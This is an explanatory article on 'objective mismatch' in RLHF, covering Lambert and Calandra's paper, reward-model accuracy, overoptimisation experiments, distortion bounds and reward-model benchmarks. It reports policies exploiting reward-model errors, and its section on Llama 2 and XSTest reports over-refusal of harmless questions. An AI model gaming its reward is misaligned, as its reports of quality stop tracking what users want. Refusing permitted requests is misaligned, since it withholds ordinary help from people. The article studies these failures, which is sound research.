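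Lambert discussed the talk in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. The post describes the hope that rewards measured with human labellers in a controlled setting mirror what later users want, and mentions a "mismatch between objectives" inside the optimisation process. On 31 October 2023, Lambert and Calandra published *The Alignment Ceiling*, which calls this problem "objective mismatch". It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it argues that RLHF will not deliver its potential benefits until researchers solve the mismatch.

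They revised the paper on 2 February 2024, apparently adding a section on direct preference optimisation and a closing remark about human preferences. The revision also cites OpenAI's 2024 acknowledgement of "cases of laziness" in ChatGPT, which was made after the first version appeared.

### Separate numbers for separate parts

The paper's central claim is that the reward model, the policy and the evaluation metrics are "numerically decoupled". Developers judge the reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the policy by the average score that the reward model gives its answers, and the finished assistant by benchmarks or by how often people prefer it to other assistants. They often train the reward model and the policy independently, and neither loss includes benchmark results. Lambert and Calandra say that the three measures often don't rise together, even though each step feeds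 the next.

"Decoupled" overstates the separation between the reward model and the policy, since the policy trains directly on the reward model's score. The missing connection is between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers a score of 2 and wrong ones a score of 1. If every held-out comparison is between a correct answer and a wrong one, its accuracy is 100 per cent. Suppose it also gives a score of 4 to long answers full of warnings, which never appeared in the comparisons. A policy trained against this model will learn to write such answers. Its average reward will at least double, but users may like it less.

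Lambert and Calandra give three broad causes of the mismatch. Engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. The available evaluations often cover only part of what people use an assistant for. Developers assume that a network trained to predict choices is a suitable reward function to optimise.

Two of these causes are beliefs held by developers. They can lead to problems such as refusals of harmless questions only indirectly, by causing developers to train for too long or release the wrong version. In the paper's example, teams working with large models, whose training is less stable, use extra computing power to search for runs in which the reward rises steadily. This makes a mismatch more likely because the teams are selecting runs by reward, which may not reflect how good the model is.

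The paper cautiously defines objective mismatch as the unproven assumption that later evaluation will correlate with the reward model's score for the current policy. This definition leaves open whether the correlation exists. Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claims that the correlation is often absent and that training too hard against the score makes a model worse.

### The three links

Lambert and Calandra connect the three parts in a triangle, with possible false assumptions on every side.

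The link between the reward model and the policy concerns how well training transfers the reward model's information to the policy without exploiting the reward model's errors. A reward model can be easy to train against and still be bad if its scores don't correlate with later evaluation. Lambert and Calandra consider this the link that involves the most engineering and therefore the most likely place for progress.

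The link between the reward model and evaluation is about whether the score suits the assistant's intended use. The paper calls this link central to solving the mismatch and focuses particularly on how developers collect preference data. It criticizes the relative lack of research on the best reward models.

The link between the policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, according to the paper. It concerns how to design training methods that raise the reward without damaging the language model's existing abilities. It is also the easiest to inspect, because developers can plot reward and benchmark scores over the same training run and see whether they diverge.

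This ranking is hard to reconcile with the definition, which places the mismatch between the current policy's reward and its later evaluation. The paper probably means that this mismatch is a symptom of a problem in the reward model. It gives no measurements to support the ranking.

Lambert and Calandra recommend holding one part fixed to find out which link is causing the problem. For example, a team looking for a reward that makes training stable should keep its evaluations the same. If it changes the reward model, the training method and the benchmarks together, it cannot tell which change produced the result.

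### From what people want to what evaluation measures

The triangle starts with the reward model, but some of the paper's remarks concern earlier steps. Together, the triangle and these remarks imply a longer chain: what people want, what raters choose, what the reward model scores, what the policy does, and what later evaluation measures.

| Step | What can go wrong | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|
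| Wants to choices | Raters differ from the eventual users | Remarks on preference data |
| Choices to reward model | The network predicts choices badly | Remarks on reward-model accuracy |
| Reward model to policy | The policy exploits errors in the score | Named link |
| Policy to evaluation | Reward rises while test results stall or fall | Named link |
| Reward model to evaluation | The score doesn't suit the intended use | Named link, which skips the policy |

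The paper notes under its second cause that evaluation can also differ from what people want. A policy might therefore do well on every available test and still disappoint its users.

The first step is the hardest to check. Lambert and Calandra suggest at the end of their revised paper that the mismatches may arise because human preferences have no formal objective. If so, researchers can compare raters' choices, reward scores and benchmark results with one another, but they have no exact target to measure them against.

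In *Lecture 8* of a later online course, Lambert gives several reasons to doubt that people's choices reveal what they want. Preferences change over time, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent. Lambert also asks whether labels collected at work apply to people using an assistant for themselves. Because companies keep their data and methods private, outsiders usually can't check whether an assistant reflects the instructions given to its raters.

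### How RLHF differs from the 2020 problem

In the 2020 experiments, Lambert and colleagues could compare a dynamics model's accuracy with the reward its controller received, because the simulator supplied that reward. RLHF has no environment that returns a true reward, so evaluation becomes a third part of the problem and introduces its own errors.

Lambert and Calandra add that the preference data come from a closed distribution that doesn't match the end users. A fixed set of comparisons contains only the prompts and answers that someone chose to show the raters, whereas a cartpole agent can collect new transitions wherever its controller takes it. Open-ended writing also fits the notion of reward less well than a control task such as keeping a pole upright, because what counts as a good answer to a vague question may not be definite.

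*Lecture 8* describes the RLHF version as "the same mismatch, one level up". In both versions, developers train a network to predict something and then optimise against its predictions. The mathematics differs, though. Lambert and Calandra treat a whole answer as one action that ends the episode, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. There is no next state to predict, so errors cannot accumulate over future states as they do in the simulation lemma.

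If a reward model's score were within $\epsilon$ of the true reward for every possible answer, a policy that always chose the highest-scoring answer would lose at most $2\epsilon$ of true reward compared with the best answer, for the same reason that an agent planning with a dynamics model loses at most twice the model's error. RLHF can't rely on this guarantee, because nobody has the true reward and the comparisons used to train the reward model cover a tiny fraction of possible answers.

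### Next-token prediction and direct preference optimisation

The paper also applies the term to ordinary language-model training, in which developers train a model to predict the next token but evaluate its complete output. Ranzato and colleagues had criticised this mismatch in 2015. Lambert and Calandra still think RLHF needs separate study, because developers rely more on the reward than on the next-token loss as a direct indicator of performance. The difference is one of degree, since Google's translation engineers in 2016 also used likelihood to decide when to end the first stage of training.

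Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Lambert and Calandra say that this reduces the mismatch between reward model and policy by tying the two together. DPO doesn't help with the choice of preference data or the quality of later evaluation, and it makes faults harder to trace because researchers can no longer study the reward model and the policy separately. Months earlier, Lambert had also raised the concern in his newsletter that optimising a proxy more directly might itself cause problems.

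### What Lambert and Calandra propose

The paper warns that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning won't transfer directly to RLHF, because they depend on the environment's true reward. It first proposes better tests of reward models, which would check whether a model scores consistently, whether someone can deliberately fool it, and whether its predicted probabilities remain accurate on unfamiliar data.

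For training, the paper suggests ensembles, which combine several reward models so that a policy can't as easily exploit one model's errors. Early results suggested that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't solve every problem. The paper also suggests two methods that had improved dynamics models: better-calibrated probabilities and losses that represent uncertainty. For the policy, it calls for algorithms designed for RLHF and for comparisons with a simpler method, in which the policy generates several answers and trains on those that score highest.

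Better data would address the earlier steps of the chain, but preference data are expensive, and nobody had shown that the public datasets could produce models that matched the best ones. In narrow fields, developers can avoid relying on opinions. The paper cites code execution as an early answer to the problem of specifying a reward, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

Evaluation also needs work. Developers commonly reported how often people preferred their assistant to a rival on a set of prompts. They could choose prompts that favoured their own model, and they often didn't publish the prompts.

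Lambert and Calandra also discuss retraining the reward model on data from users, which Schulman had described as OpenAI's way of making ChatGPT less evasive and wordy. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, people can reject the resulting answers, and the next reward model can learn from those rejections. Retraining resembles distribution correction for dynamics models, since the new data come from the region the current policy visits. It also adds a second feedback loop, which complicates the engineering.

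### Were Llama 2's refusals a mismatch?

The paper's most prominent example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. Lambert and Calandra blame reward models that overvalue phrases such as safety warnings, and policies that learn to exploit this. They cite *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which tested several models on 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to gut a fish. The table shows how often each model refused. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's question.

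| Model | System prompt | Full refusals (%) | Partial refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta's original | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 | none | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | safety instructions | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | standard | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Removing the system prompt reduced Llama 2's full refusals from 95 to 35, and adding one to Mistral 7B raised its full refusals from 2 to 24. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on instructions supplied after training, although Llama 2's training may have made it unusually sensitive to them. GPT-4, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, refused far less often than Llama 2 did with its original prompt, so RLHF does not always produce that many refusals.

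Röttger and colleagues suggest a different cause, "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. If "kill" appears mainly in dangerous requests during training, a model may learn to refuse any request that contains it. More varied examples could correct this without changing the objective.

The same fault can appear without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained an earlier LLaMA model to imitate written answers. They used 20,000 general instructions and added 100 to 2,000 unsafe requests paired with safe replies, most of them refusals. A few hundred of these pairs made the model much safer, but with too many it began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

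Llama 2 also learned from safe demonstrations before the safety stage of its RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the model generalised from these demonstrations early in development. The excessive refusals could therefore have come from imitation, RLHF or both. To separate these causes, the developers would have had to ask the model the same harmless questions before and after the safety stage.

One of Meta's own checks better illustrates the paper's concern. The developers used their safety and helpfulness reward models to score answers from versions trained with and without adversarial prompts in RLHF. Safety scores rose, as expected after training to raise them. The comparison could not reveal an error in the safety reward model, because that same model produced the safety scores.

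Lambert later gave the refusals less weight as evidence. In his textbook, he calls it "inaccurate" to attribute them to the training methods, and points to the developers' data guidelines and to system prompts. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, he says the refusals largely reflect an overly cautious period of development.

A deliberate preference for caution can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because Meta is unlikely to have wanted it to refuse to help users kill a Linux process. If Meta did want a very cautious assistant, the optimisation worked to that extent, and the conflict was between the developer's aims and the users' wishes.

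Lambert and Calandra say their term also covers competing objectives and poor generalisation to new cases, two causes that other researchers had proposed for failures of safety training. The term's breadth makes it less useful for diagnosis, because it does not indicate which remedy to try. A developer might address competing objectives by changing the balance between helpfulness and caution, but poor generalisation by collecting more varied examples.

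### Wordiness, hedging and laziness

ChatGPT's wordiness, hedging and repeated phrases fit the theory more naturally, because a reward model can easily overvalue a style. But raters may have chosen longer answers, in which case the reward model would have learned their taste correctly. *Lecture 9* reports that average users on a public comparison site also prefer long answers, because such answers look more thorough and trustworthy.

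To locate the error, researchers would have to measure length at each step. They could check how often raters choose the longer answer, whether the reward model still scores it higher when the content is the same, and whether the policy's answers keep getting longer after users stop finding them better. The paper reports none of these measurements for ChatGPT.

Laziness is harder to explain this way, because a reward model that favours length should discourage short, incomplete answers. A different error could explain it, but the paper does not identify one, and OpenAI's acknowledgement of the behaviour does not establish its cause.

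Lambert and Calandra also take it as a sign of mismatch that RLHF-trained models did best with special prompts such as "thinking step by step". They predict that solving the mismatch would make such prompts unnecessary. Another explanation is that writing out intermediate steps can help a model solve a problem whatever objective it was trained on.

### What 60 to 75 per cent accuracy means

The paper reports that reward models usually reach a maximum accuracy of 60 to 75 per cent on held-out comparisons. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but the highest possible accuracy depends on how much people disagree. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, three raters in four prefer the same one. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen rater 75 per cent of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen raters would agree on only 62.5 per cent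 of pairs ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$).

A reward model that scores 75 per cent could therefore be perfect if people often disagreed about which response was better, or mediocre if they mostly agreed. Lambert and Calandra recognise this problem and call for research into the highest accuracy achievable on different kinds of preference data. Accuracy also treats all errors alike, although their effects on a policy differ. Scattered errors may leave the policy little to exploit, while a small but consistent bonus for one phrase rewards the policy for using that phrase everywhere.

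The pairwise loss in the paper's equation 1 has a reversed sign. This looks like a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the correct aim. The argument does not depend on the formula.

The strongest evidence the paper cites for harm from optimisation is a controlled experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the score the original model gave eventually fell. This isolates the effect Lambert and Calandra describe, but with simulated raters. Lambert had complained in his newsletter that public research on overoptimisation relied on such simulations.

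## From raters' choices to reward model to policy: what the tests show, 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Calandra described the steps from people's wishes to a finished assistant but measured none of them. Other researchers have studied two of these steps closely. Most of the work on the step from raters' choices to reward model is mathematical. The step from reward model to policy has been studied in experiments, most of them with simulated raters.

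### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, however much raters disagree about it. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what that score has to cover, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

Suppose 100 raters each compare a short answer with a long one, and 60 choose the short one. The reward model learns to score the short answer 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of being chosen. It learns the same gap whether all 100 raters were nearly indifferent or 60 firmly wanted brevity and 40 firmly wanted detail. A policy strongly optimised for this score will write short answers for everybody, which does little harm in the first case but fails the 40 who wanted detail in the second.

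The missing information is how strongly each person feels. Some developers collect it. Raters of early versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model.

### How much averaging can cost users

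Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much users can lose because of this. They give every user a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, and let each user choose according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{user chooses } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently people choose what they value. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

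A population with two kinds of user shows where the loss comes from, again with $\beta = 5$.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 70 per cent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.269 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.486 |

B wins 51.4 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher, although A is worth more than twice as much to the average user. The minority's preference is five times as strong as the majority's, but the minority's chance of choosing A is only about twice as far from one half as the majority's.

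If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Collecting more data doesn't help. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every pair of answers splits the votes evenly, yet one answer is worth far more than the rest. The votes then contain no clue to which answer that is. When each user makes several comparisons, a sufficiently clever method might find a clue in the pattern of one person's choices, but RLHF does not look for one.

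The table shows their results for RLHF and for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which does not use a reward score. NLHF looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

| Method | Distortion if the policy may choose any answer | Distortion if the policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |
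| NLHF | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Direct preference optimisation does exactly as well as RLHF in this analysis. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, also fits a single Bradley-Terry score for each model to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues therefore warn that the site's top-ranked model may not be the most useful one on average.

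### The case in which RLHF fails badly

The exponential result comes from a case with three answers. With $\beta = 5$, it can look like this:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97 per cent of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 3 per cent of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of comparisons won against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Answer c is the best, but the starting model almost never writes it, and the limit on how far the policy may drift keeps it rare. Training can shift the policy freely only between a and b. In the comparison data, c is about 150 times as common as either of them, so the reward model's scores for a and b depend almost entirely on how each compares with c. There b does slightly better, because a few users strongly prefer it. RLHF therefore moves the policy to b, which is worth 0.03 to the average user, although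 it could have moved it to a, which is worth 0.194.

The ratio here is about 6.5. It reaches about 500 when $\beta = 10$, the minority is two users in 10,000 and $c$ is correspondingly more common. NLHF avoids the error because it uses the direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and $a$ wins 71 per cent of these when $\beta = 5$.

Gölz and colleagues point out that their example depends on a large difference between the answers raters compared and the answers the starting model writes. They leave open what happens to RLHF when the two match.

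### A defence of RLHF

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of answers in the comparison data and the distribution under the starting model. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of $\beta$, so RLHF does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second narrows the first result without contradicting it.

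The three-answer case requires a very large mismatch. Gölz and colleagues limit the policy to a KL divergence of $\log 2$, which is just enough to move all its probability to a or to b. Under that limit, the policy could still write c one time in a hundred unless the starting model gave c a probability below about $10^{-32}$. A model may well give one exact text a probability that small, but it is unlikely to do so for a whole kind of answer that dominates the comparisons.

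A developer can avoid most of this mismatch by asking raters to compare answers from the model about to be trained. Reusing comparisons of other models' answers brings the risk back. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

Both papers' bounds describe worst cases for a single prompt and assume that one person's utility can be added to another's, so they don't measure how much real users lose. One group may also do badly even when the average is good, a problem studied in work such as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

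### A reward model in place of people

Researchers need a definite measure of quality to study the next step on its own, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues got one from their simulated rater. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The "proxy" reward models trained on those labels had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the experiment had no rater disagreement or inconsistency. Any failure had to come from the proxy's errors or the way the optimisation used them.

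They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score $R$ first rose and then fell, and two curves fitted it well:

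$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the distortion results. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The curves predict the distance $d$ at which quality peaks and optimization should stop. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and quality falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and quality falls back to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance.

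Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-$n$ curve by prediction. They chose its form from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with $n$ up to 60,000, and the curve still fitted. The extrapolation was smaller than the increase in $n$ suggests, because the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so its square root, $d$, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement learning curve was weaker, because the team fitted it to the early part of the runs and extrapolated to the rest. That curve also cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

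Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores and a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

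The usual penalty on drifting from the starting model did not change the gold score at any given distance from that model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. By contrast, Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

The curve also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh labels raises the final gold score. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds instead of one, and the constants stay the same in each round, the score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it.

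### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then favors both higher quality and lucky noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

Answer quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the answers become more unusual. For instance, a proxy may learn from its comparisons that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error mainly caused the decline they saw.

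Evidence from other settings supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. In an experiment at Anthropic, also from 2022 and described in Lambert's textbook, Bai and colleagues split human preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. A policy trained against the first model initially scored better on both, but after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the second. Two reward models trained on the same raters' choices may share errors, so this test can miss some of the damage to the policy.

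Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, yet quality still peaks and then falls as optimisation continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. A simple quadratic in $d$, which Gao's team had used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that quality peaks than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

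Gao and colleagues say the main limit of their work is that it measures the gap between a proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. That second gap also matters when raters approve of answers that only look good.

### Four answers and two reward models

Developers need to choose a reward model before they use computing power to train a policy. They usually test reward models for accuracy, but a small example shows how this can mislead.

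Four answers have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reward model A ranks them correctly except that it swaps the top two. Reward model B puts the best answer first but ranks the other three in reverse. A orders five of the six pairs correctly and B only three, no better than chance. But the top-ranked answer has quality 3 under A and 4 under B.

Accuracy still has some use here, because the result depends on how hard the policy optimises. Suppose the system draws some of the four answers at random, without repeats, and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

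| Answers drawn | Average quality with A | Average quality with B | With a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The more accurate model is clearly better when there are two answers to choose from, level with the other at three, and worse with all four. The result of strong optimisation depends mostly on how a model orders the top answers. The column for A also shows a small example of overoptimisation, since quality rises to 3.25 and then drops to 3.00.

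### Accuracy and outcomes with simulated raters

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the relation in a setting like Gao's. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of a gold model and a proxy. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

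$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The other two are the policies obtained by optimising against the proxy and against the gold model.

The proxy's accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent trials would. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

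If the proxies' errors were pure noise, this should not have happened. For normally distributed quality and noise, the relation that Wen and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{share of each extra point that is real} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

With a proxy that agrees with true quality on 60 per cent of pairs, about a tenth of each extra point of score would then be real improvement. The share would be half at 75 per cent agreement and about nine tenths at 90 per cent. The experiment produced clear exceptions. As optimisation continued, quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although the proxies were about as accurate in both cases.

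The choice of test pairs also mattered. For best-of-$n$, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test paired middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, the most useful pairs compared very good answers with middling ones. We would expect this from the four-answer example.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation with the outcome from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-$n$ and from 0.642 to 0.671 for reinforcement learning. Both increases are smaller than the reported uncertainty of the two-answer test.

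### Accuracy and outcomes with human voters

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. It measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, using 2,985 prompts that cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out how its scores relate to success in RLHF.

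Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did so with real people. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer the reward model scored highest, as the chosen answer, with one of the others, as the rejected answer. They then trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The table shows the results alongside each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on five standard benchmarks.

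| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| (starting model, no further training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

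Four of the nine reward models produced a policy no better than the one they started with, and the largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy. The scores fall within a small range. On the usual scale for such scores, the best policy would beat the starting model in about 55 per cent of votes.

The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. Its correlation with the final scores reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final scores.

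Both findings need some caution. With nine reward models, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the team had tried many measures on the same nine before singling this one out. The test votes and the votes that decided the outcome also came from the same website, which favoured a match. The team had deliberately picked models near the top of RewardBench's ranking, and a benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones but still fail to order the best, as BLEU did with translation systems.

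The most accurate of the nine reward models matched only 66.6 per cent of the individual votes, and a combination of several language models acting as judges matched 68.6 per cent. The votes came from 6,120 people, and disagreement among them probably explains part of the gap between these figures and 100 per cent.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be almost useless for training.

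Because reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average, as MIXER did, the updates are tiny if all the answers that the policy tends to write receive nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers, and show that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

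If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every reward by a large number would increase the variance, so researchers need to put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model's variance then depends on how widely its scores differ across the answers that this particular policy is likely to write. The model may separate good answers from terrible ones very well and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy writes.

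The problem does not affect best-of-$n$, which uses only the ranking. There, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The team tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

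| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The sixth model, which was perfectly accurate, improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, using learned reward models even worked better than using the true scores, whose variance was only 0.256. This advantage faded over longer training, because quality levelled off sooner with a learned reward and could start to fall.

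After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations depend heavily on the compressed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues also say that the relation varies with the choice of reward models. With so few models, the interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.98.

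Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers both fall from the first row to the fifth, so the experiment separates the two measures only through the artificial sixth model. It does show convincingly that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. Of the five, the reward model with the lowest accuracy on other models' answers had the highest variance and the highest accuracy on the policy's own answers.

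Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best one varied by policy. Training with the least accurate model, which had the highest variance, raised that model's own score the most, but true quality did not rise to match. A single ranking of reward models therefore doesn't show developers which one works best for their policy.

Wen and colleagues disagree on one practical point. In their tests, accuracy did not consistently predict the outcome any better when it was measured on answers from the policy about to be trained. This may be because the two teams made their reward models differently. Wen's team trained all of its reward models on the same answers with different amounts of label noise, so none was especially weak on the policy's own answers. Razin's team varied which answers the reward models were trained on, which is also how public reward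 models differ.

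## How trained policies fare on later evaluation, 2022 to 2026

A policy that has raised its reward can still do badly on later tests. Its scores on other tasks may fall, or people may approve of more of its answers although no more of them are correct. The test may also favour the same superficial features as the reward, so that scores rise whether or not the answers are better.

### What InstructGPT lost

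In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continues any text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. But RLHF alone lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. The OpenAI team called this kind of loss an "alignment tax" and feared that it would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

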